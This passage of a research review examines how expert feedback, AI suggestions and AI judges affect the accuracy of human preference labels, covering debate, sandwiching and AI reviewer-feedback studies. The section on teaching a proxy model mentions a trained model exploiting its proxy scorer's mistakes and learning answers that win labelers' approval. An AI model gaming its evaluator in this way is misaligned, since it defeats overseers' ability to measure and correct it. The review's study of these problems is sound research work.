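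An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues comes closer to that comparison. Participants who could question GPT-3.5 scored 69%, and those who also read its arguments for both answers scored 73%. The model alone scored 75%, significantly better than the first group but not the second. The arguments were a single exchange, as in the DeepMind study. The people judging COVID-19 claims, however, could ask questions and see each side respond to the other. The extra rounds may have made debate more useful, but the tasks and models also differed.

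Even the COVID-19 study gave little reason to use human judges. An AI judge that read the debates was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as the human judges, and AI judges given the beliefs and backgrounds of particular people were right 78.5% of the time.

### Suggested labels can change the standard

Some tasks have no expert answer to compare labels with, and on these tasks AI assistance can make labels look more reliable than they are. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowd workers to label quotes from community discussions, mainly about vaccination in New York. A quote could have several of 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for someone whose relatives had influenced their decision. Five people judged each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some of the 410 participants saw labels that an AI model had suggested.

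Only 40% of GPT-4's labels matched the majority's when people worked without suggestions, but 81–87% matched when other people saw GPT-4's labels first, depending on how the software displayed them. Seeing the labels also changed what the data seemed to show. The unassisted majority applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, but the count was 19 when people saw GPT-4's labels as text.

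Suggestions also made people more confident, though not faster. Nobody established which labels were right, so it would be a mistake to call all of this over-reliance. GPT-4 may have identified themes that the crowd workers missed. Schroeder and colleagues used the majority view of unassisted workers as their baseline, and those workers had agreed only weakly or moderately with each other in an earlier check.

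The clearer danger is the circularity of scoring a model against labels it influenced. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines how many of its labels were right with how many of the right labels it found, was 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the score rose because the human labels had moved closer to them.

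Feedback to labelers could make this worse. If a project used such labels as gold items, it would tell labelers they were wrong whenever they disagreed with the model, and their growing agreement with the "experts" would look like progress. The people who set the standard should therefore judge the items before they see any AI suggestions. Otherwise, high agreement among them may only mean that they all saw the same suggestions. The five labelers unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and 38% when the software highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance.

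### AI comments on people's own reviews

AI-written feedback leaves the first judgement to the person, which avoids some of these problems. The main test took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference where researchers review each other's papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned papers to three equal groups, in which all, half or none of a paper's reviews would get AI comments. They selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and used another 22,364 as a control group.

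An hour after a selected reviewer submitted a review, an automated system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read it alongside the paper and look for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model drafted comments, and further steps merged them and removed any that were inaccurate or petty. Automated tests then checked the result before the system posted it. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

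Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect, because the first group excludes reviews that needed no comments and the control group includes them. Reviewers revised at least 22% of all the reviews selected for feedback. Because the assignment was random, the comments almost certainly caused most of the extra revisions.

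The evidence that the reviews improved is weaker. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with their original versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these 100 from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the comments, so the result is little evidence about reviewers who made only small changes. Revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, and the paper cites research showing that people tend to rate longer reviews more highly, a bias also found in some preference labels.

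Some reviewers seem to have copied the AI's suggestions without adding anything. One had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The AI suggested asking how the method might be adapted to object detection and what challenges would arise. The reviewer copied both questions word for word into the review. This gave the authors something more specific to answer, but the reviewer's judgement of the paper may not have changed.

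Another reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's language model. The AI pointed out that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. This feedback corrected an oversight, which is closer to what a labeler needs. Such comments were rare because the system could make one only if it was certain of the mistake and could quote the passage that proved it.

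The revisions to reviews don't show whether reviewers' verdicts moved closer to an expert's, because the researchers didn't compare scores with an independent standard. The AI also never saw the reviewers' scores. Neither the average change in score nor the share of papers accepted differed significantly between the two groups. An independent standard would also be hard to find. In 2014, two committees at another AI conference assessed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

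The trial also did not test whether reviewers learned to write more specific criticism. Each comment concerned a review that the person could still change, so its immediate effect was closer to help with editing. Testing for learning would require later reviews by the same people, written without comments. The researchers stored no information that identified reviewers, which protected privacy but prevented them from following anyone from one review to the next. Some reviewers may also have received comments on one paper and been in the control group for another. If they applied what they had learned to both, the trial would underestimate the effect of feedback.

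*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) documents how people responded to an AI feedback tool during a real review process. Under the plan for NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment*, reviewers work with a language model in different ways, and senior reviewers assess the resulting reviews without knowing which kind of help each reviewer had. These assessments should measure review quality better than the revision rate does, but measuring learning would still require a follow-up without AI.

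In a comparable trial for preference labels, a random half of the labelers would read AI comments on some of their past choices, and then all the labelers would judge new pairs without help. Jain and colleagues suggest drawing on education research to develop AI assistance that teaches raters. Gold items would be a sensible place to start, because the expert has already supplied the answer and the AI would only have to explain it. The AI could still give the wrong reason, for example that the expert preferred an answer because it was short, when the expert had noticed a false claim in the longer one. An expert should therefore check a sample of the explanations before labelers see them.

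## What can labeler feedback contribute when experts are scarce or out of their depth?

Feedback to labelers needs a trustworthy verdict to compare their labels with, so its value depends on what experts can judge. Experts may have time to label only a small sample. They may reach a verdict slowly, or only once the outcome is known. On some tasks, they may not be able to judge reliably.

### Where the reference would come from

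If experts can label a small sample, their labels serve as the reference, either as gold items or as the expert set for influence scores. The main danger is that labelers will repeat an expert's error on every similar comparison, so a second expert's time is better spent checking the gold items than checking the same number of ordinary labels.

A late verdict comes from either an expert's slow review or the outcome. For example, a lawyer may learn whether a contract clause protects a client only in a dispute years later. If feedback takes six months, a labeler who judges 200 comparisons a week would complete 5,200 before hearing about a mistake. Outcomes are also noisy. Suppose the better of two pieces of advice succeeds 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. A labeler who always chose the better advice would see it fail in 40% of cases, and telling this labeler from someone flipping a coin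 would take about 100 outcomes. A project could shorten the wait by using old cases with the outcomes removed, if the labelers don't already know those outcomes and new cases resemble the old ones.

If no expert can judge the whole task, specialists may still be able to rule answers out. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes to evaluate and train models with such verdicts. For instance, a cardiologist may not know what a patient has but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. The same verdicts could measure labelers. Suppose each question has $K$ options, and the specialist is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones. If a labeler chooses the ruled-out option on a share $q$ of the questions, the labeler's accuracy is

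$$A = 1 - (K-1)\,q$$

With four options and $q = 0.1$, the labeler's estimated accuracy is 70%. Calculating this doesn't require knowing any right answers, but the labeler would hear about only a third of their mistakes. The estimate is also too high if specialists mostly rule out implausible options that no labeler would choose.

A project without experts could also plant errors, for example by breaking one step of a proof known to be correct. Labelers would then get reliable feedback on whether they found the broken step. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the errors a capable model makes, so finding them wouldn't show that labelers can check the model's own work.

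### What sandwiching allows experts to do

Bowman and colleagues ran their 2022 sandwiching experiment with ten people from the data-labeling company Surge AI, five for each of two tasks. One task used exam questions from MMLU, which often need specialised knowledge. The other used questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words, and gave participants at most five minutes per question. Participants answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and then another 100 without it.

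| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with chatbot, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Help from the chatbot closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. These figures leave out the best participant on each task, who already outscored the chatbot without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Even on the MMLU questions where the four people's combined vote showed the most confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

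These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the chatbot dates from 2022 and a model that beat the experts' estimated scores would no longer fall between non-experts and experts, as sandwiching requires. Researchers still use the design on other tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people with little knowledge of software development guide a model that writes product requirements, and an expert evaluator judges how well the result matches what those people wanted.

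The 2022 experiment also gave participants feedback by showing them the right answer after each question, as with a visible gold item. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. With eight people each answering about 50 questions per half, the standard error is roughly 3 points, so the true effect could have been several points in either direction. Bowman and colleagues revealed the answers so that participants could see which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. They hadn't expected the answers to teach anything reusable about such varied subjects.

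They acknowledge that this departs from the full design, which has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it does the task properly. Experts evaluate the result only after that. In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the method and try again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, without correction from the experts. Showing participants the answers removes much of the difficulty, because they no longer have to work out when their method is reliable enough.

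Expert-based feedback during the work relaxes the test in the same way. A good result would show that a few experts can pass their judgement on to many people, but not that people can supervise a model whose work the experts can't judge. For follow-up work, Bowman and colleagues suggested letting participants practise on a different task from the one in the final test. Labelers could then learn from experts without seeing answers to the test task, though this would help only if what they learned carried over.

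### Do lessons from easy items carry over to hard ones?

Feedback on items experts can judge might also help labelers judge items experts can't. Some of the closest evidence comes from studies of visual perception. In *Differences in the Time Course of Learning*, participants learned to tell apart dot patterns that formed spirals at different angles. One group trained on an easy pair (10° and 80°) and another on a hard pair (35° and 55°). After three sessions, both groups had improved on the hard pair, but the group that had trained on it improved more. Some of the easy group's gain may have come from taking the same test twice.

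Researchers disagree about whether learners should start with easy items or hard ones. *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images* (Roads, Xu and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments supporting each order. An early hard item may force learners to drop a rule that is too simple. In the paper's own experiment, novices learned to distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions, and neither order was clearly better.

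In *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning*, Pashler and Mozer found that starting with easy items helped only when it was hard to see which feature mattered. The advantage disappeared when they told people which feature to look at. So if experts can name the quality that labelers overlook, explaining it may work as well as ordering examples from easy to hard. But Roads and colleagues report that training doctors with a checklist of melanoma's warning signs has been largely ineffective, partly because harmless lesions can show the same signs.

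None of these experiments tests whether people can surpass their teachers, since the researchers knew the right answer to every item. The tasks also involve perception, while a labeler judging a hard response may not know a relevant fact or be able to follow an argument.

An experiment on preference labels could use response pairs that experts have sorted by difficulty, according to how long they needed and how often they agreed. It would need three groups of labelers:

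- One group judges easy pairs and sees the experts' choices and reasons.
- Another judges the same easy pairs and sees nothing.
- A third judges hard pairs and sees the experts' choices and reasons.

All three groups would then judge new hard pairs without help. The gap between the first two groups would measure how much feedback on easy pairs helps with hard ones, and the third group would show how much direct teaching could achieve. If each labeler judged 100 test pairs and labelers' underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points, the researchers would need about 55 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

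The test should include some pairs on which applying the lesson from the easy pairs would lead labelers to choose the wrong response. Labelers should also state their confidence, since success on easy pairs could make them overconfident on hard ones. A good result would make it more plausible that labelers can judge pairs slightly too hard for experts, but the evidence would still come from pairs that experts can judge. No experiment can score labelers on pairs for which nobody has a reliable answer.

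### Teaching a model instead of a person

Experts could also spend their time teaching a model to judge. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) study tasks where experts can judge outputs well, but only a small number of them. A weaker "proxy" model scores the outputs during training, and the expert's written comments improve the proxy.

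Training alternates between two stages. A language model first learns to produce outputs that the proxy scores highly. After a while, the model starts to exploit the proxy's mistakes, so the proxy's scores may keep rising while the expert's scores fall. The researchers then collect the expert's comments on new outputs, update the proxy and resume training. They can update the proxy by putting guidance in its prompt (in-context learning) or by adjusting its weights (fine-tuning).

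They tested this on Qwen3-8B, which wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote experiment plans for AI alignment research. They measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100% is the improvement from having the expert score every output.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with a basic prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Expert guidance in the prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
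| Fine-tuning on expert comments | 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning worked well on both models. Guidance in the prompt helped Qwen3-8B, but for Haiku 4.5 it was generally no better than the basic prompt. After every update, a Qwen3-8B proxy that learned only from the expert's numerical scores became unreliable within 200 training steps. A proxy that learned from written comments without the scores did as well as one that learned from both.

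The experiment used stronger Claude models in place of human experts, which Ye and Benton note simplifies what real experts prefer. They also ran each method only once or twice. The number of expert judgements needed, though reduced, was still large. The guidance for the Qwen3-8B proxy used around 3,000, which would take a human expert 500 hours at ten minutes each. Each set of written rules drew on only ten of these judgements, and most of the rest were used to choose between versions and check for exploitation.

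People may need fewer examples than models do. In Doroudi and colleagues' web-search experiment, workers improved by 13 points after reading two expert solutions. But the tasks given to people and models are too different for a fair comparison. Nobody seems to have given human labelers and a model the same expert comments and then tested both on the same items. One update to a model improves all its later judgements, whereas a project must teach each new labeler.

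Ye and Benton also found that after the language model had trained against the proxy, fresh expert guidance in the prompt generally could not restore the proxy's original agreement with the expert. Labelers may face a similar problem as a model learns to produce answers that win their approval, so gold items from an early version of the model could teach them to find mistakes it no longer makes.

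### Using experts to rewrite the instructions

Experts can improve the codebook, the written definitions and rules that all labelers follow, instead of correcting individual labels. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for the places where a codebook most needed work. Two education experts had spent six months developing the codebook for transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Each thing a tutor said got one of 29 labels or none.

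The researchers took the earliest version and had six language models from different companies apply it to 6,595 new remarks. They then measured how much the models disagreed about each remark:

$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 6}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the six models that chose label $c$. $D$ is 0 if they all chose the same label, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if they all chose different labels. Strong disagreement suggests that a rule is missing or ambiguous.

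The experts gave input on the disputed cases in three ways, and another language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, wrote the revisions. The six models then applied each codebook to 4,032 expert-labeled remarks that were not used in the revision process.

| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | 53.4% | – |
| Revised by AI alone | 53.1% | None |
| Experts approve or edit the AI's revisions | 52.0–53.7% | 0.9 hours |
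| Experts answer questions about the disputes | 55.2–60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts label disputed cases and give reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own final version | 57.8% | About 300 hours for the whole project |

We can't conclude that three hours can replace 300, because the two experts had already finished the project and their answers drew on six months of experience, including work on the 4,032 test remarks. They also used the methods in a fixed order, with labeling and reasons last. Their final codebook may have scored poorly partly because, when the rules changed, they didn't revise the labels they had already agreed on.

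AI revisions alone didn't help, so the improvement probably came from what the experts added. Experts added little when they reviewed the AI's proposals and much more when they judged cases themselves without seeing the models' answers. This is another reason to ask experts for their own judgment before showing them anything an AI has drafted.

Choosing cases by disagreement may have been less important. None of the methods gave experts randomly chosen cases for comparison, and Ye and Benton found that choosing examples by disagreement or uncertainty was no better than choosing at random. Disagreement also can't reveal mistakes that all the models share.

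The experiment tested instructions for AI labelers, and a codebook that suits models may be harder for people to read, as He et al. warn. But the experts' 120 labels and reasons could also serve as gold items with explanations for human labelers.

### Are human labelers still needed?

AI companies keep much of their preference data private, so outsiders can't easily tell how they now divide labeling and evaluation between people and AI judges. Published research supports both a smaller role for ordinary labelers and a continuing need for people to check the AI judges.

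He et al. argue that AI has taken over many of the simpler annotation tasks that once needed large numbers of crowd workers, and that the remaining problem is how to use a little expert input well. Recchia et al. cite a review of 106 experiments in which human-AI teams did worse on average than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Where the AI was better than the people, adding people usually lowered performance. If a labeler is less accurate than an AI judge even after feedback, the project may have little reason to ask the labeler.

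But AI judges have biases of their own. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible judges were to 12 of them. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 35.2 overall, while three models from 2025 scored between 10.2 and 12.3, so the newer judges were much less susceptible. They still resisted some biases better than others. One of the three, o4-mini, scored 5.6 for undue trust in authority but 30.5 for length, a bias that also affects many human labelers. Newer models may have improved further, but somebody has to check, and a second AI judge may share the bias.

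A judge's errors can also distort a comparison between models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating a judge's verdicts as the truth, and builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If 80% of one model's answers are good and 60% of another's, the judge approves 76% and 62%, so the difference looks like 14 points when it is 20. A project can correct for known error rates, but it needs trusted labels to measure them. *Metric Match* (2026) notes that developers often compare judges with a sample of human labels before relying on them.

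This leaves people to provide a trustworthy sample of the labels rather than most of them. Feedback would still matter if experts can't supply enough of that sample, but it would go to a small group checking difficult cases.

### What could 500 expert labels buy?

A project with 500 expert labels could add them to the training data, use them to teach labelers, or use them to calibrate an AI judge. The following comparison rests on made-up but plausible numbers:

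- The project needs labels for 20,000 comparisons. Labelers match the experts on 75% of them, and an AI judge matches them on 80%.
- An expert label costs $25 (15 minutes at $100 an hour), a labeler's label costs $1, and an AI judgement costs $0.05.
- The project keeps 100 of the expert labels for testing and uses the other 400.
- Forty labelers each judge 50 gold items before they start, and this raises their accuracy by 2 points.
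- Calibration also raises the AI judge's accuracy by 2 points.

| Use of the expert labels | Total cost | Labels that match the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None, people label everything | $20,000 | 15,000 |
| Replace 400 of the labelers' labels | $32,500 | 15,100 |
| Give feedback to labelers | $34,500 | 15,400 |
| None, AI judge labels everything | $1,000 | 16,000 |
| Calibrate the AI judge | $13,500 | 16,400 |

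Replacing 400 labels fixes only 100 mistakes, because the other 300 were already right. Influence scores could help the experts find more mistakes. If 47% of the labels they checked were wrong, as in Min and colleagues' list of 100 suspects, they would fix 188 of the 400, though the rate would probably fall further down the list. Feedback and calibration each add 400 matching labels, and their benefit grows with the size of the project. With a gain of 2 points, feedback fixes more labels than replacing randomly chosen ones only if the project has more than 5,000 comparisons.

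The AI judge does better mainly because the example assumes it is cheaper and more accurate to begin with. If it matched the experts on only 70% of a harder set of comparisons, calibration would bring it to 14,400 matching labels, fewer than untrained labelers would provide. Its mistakes may also be biased in one direction, and a reward model would then learn them more readily than the labelers' scattered mistakes.

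The gain from calibration is as uncertain as the gain from feedback. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) used up to 100 human labels per task to learn how to translate a judge's ratings into human ones, and report an average improvement in agreement of 142% across 29 tasks. But a few extreme cases dominate this average. For Claude 3 Sonnet, two tasks account for about 103 of its 116.5 percentage points of average improvement. In one of them, the judge had called questions "non-serious" where a nurse called them "not medical", so relabeling one category raised agreement from 6% to 80%. The method can't do much for preference labels, because with only two possible answers it can only keep the judge's choices, reverse them or always give the same answer. On a test where judges chose the better of two responses, accuracy didn't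 change. Calibrating a preference judge would need richer information, such as the experts' reasons in He and colleagues' study.

The 100 test labels are also too few to confirm a gain of 2 points, which would change the result on only two of them. To know whether its money was well spent, a project would need a larger test set or a larger improvement.

The same 400 expert labels can replace labelers' choices, serve as gold items and calibrate a judge, as long as the test labels are kept out of all three uses. Once the project has paid for the expert labels, feedback costs only the $2,000 for labelers' time on the gold items. That money could instead buy two more votes on each of 1,000 comparisons, which would fix about 94 labels if labelers' mistakes were independent. Feedback would fix more if it raised accuracy by more than about half a percentage point.
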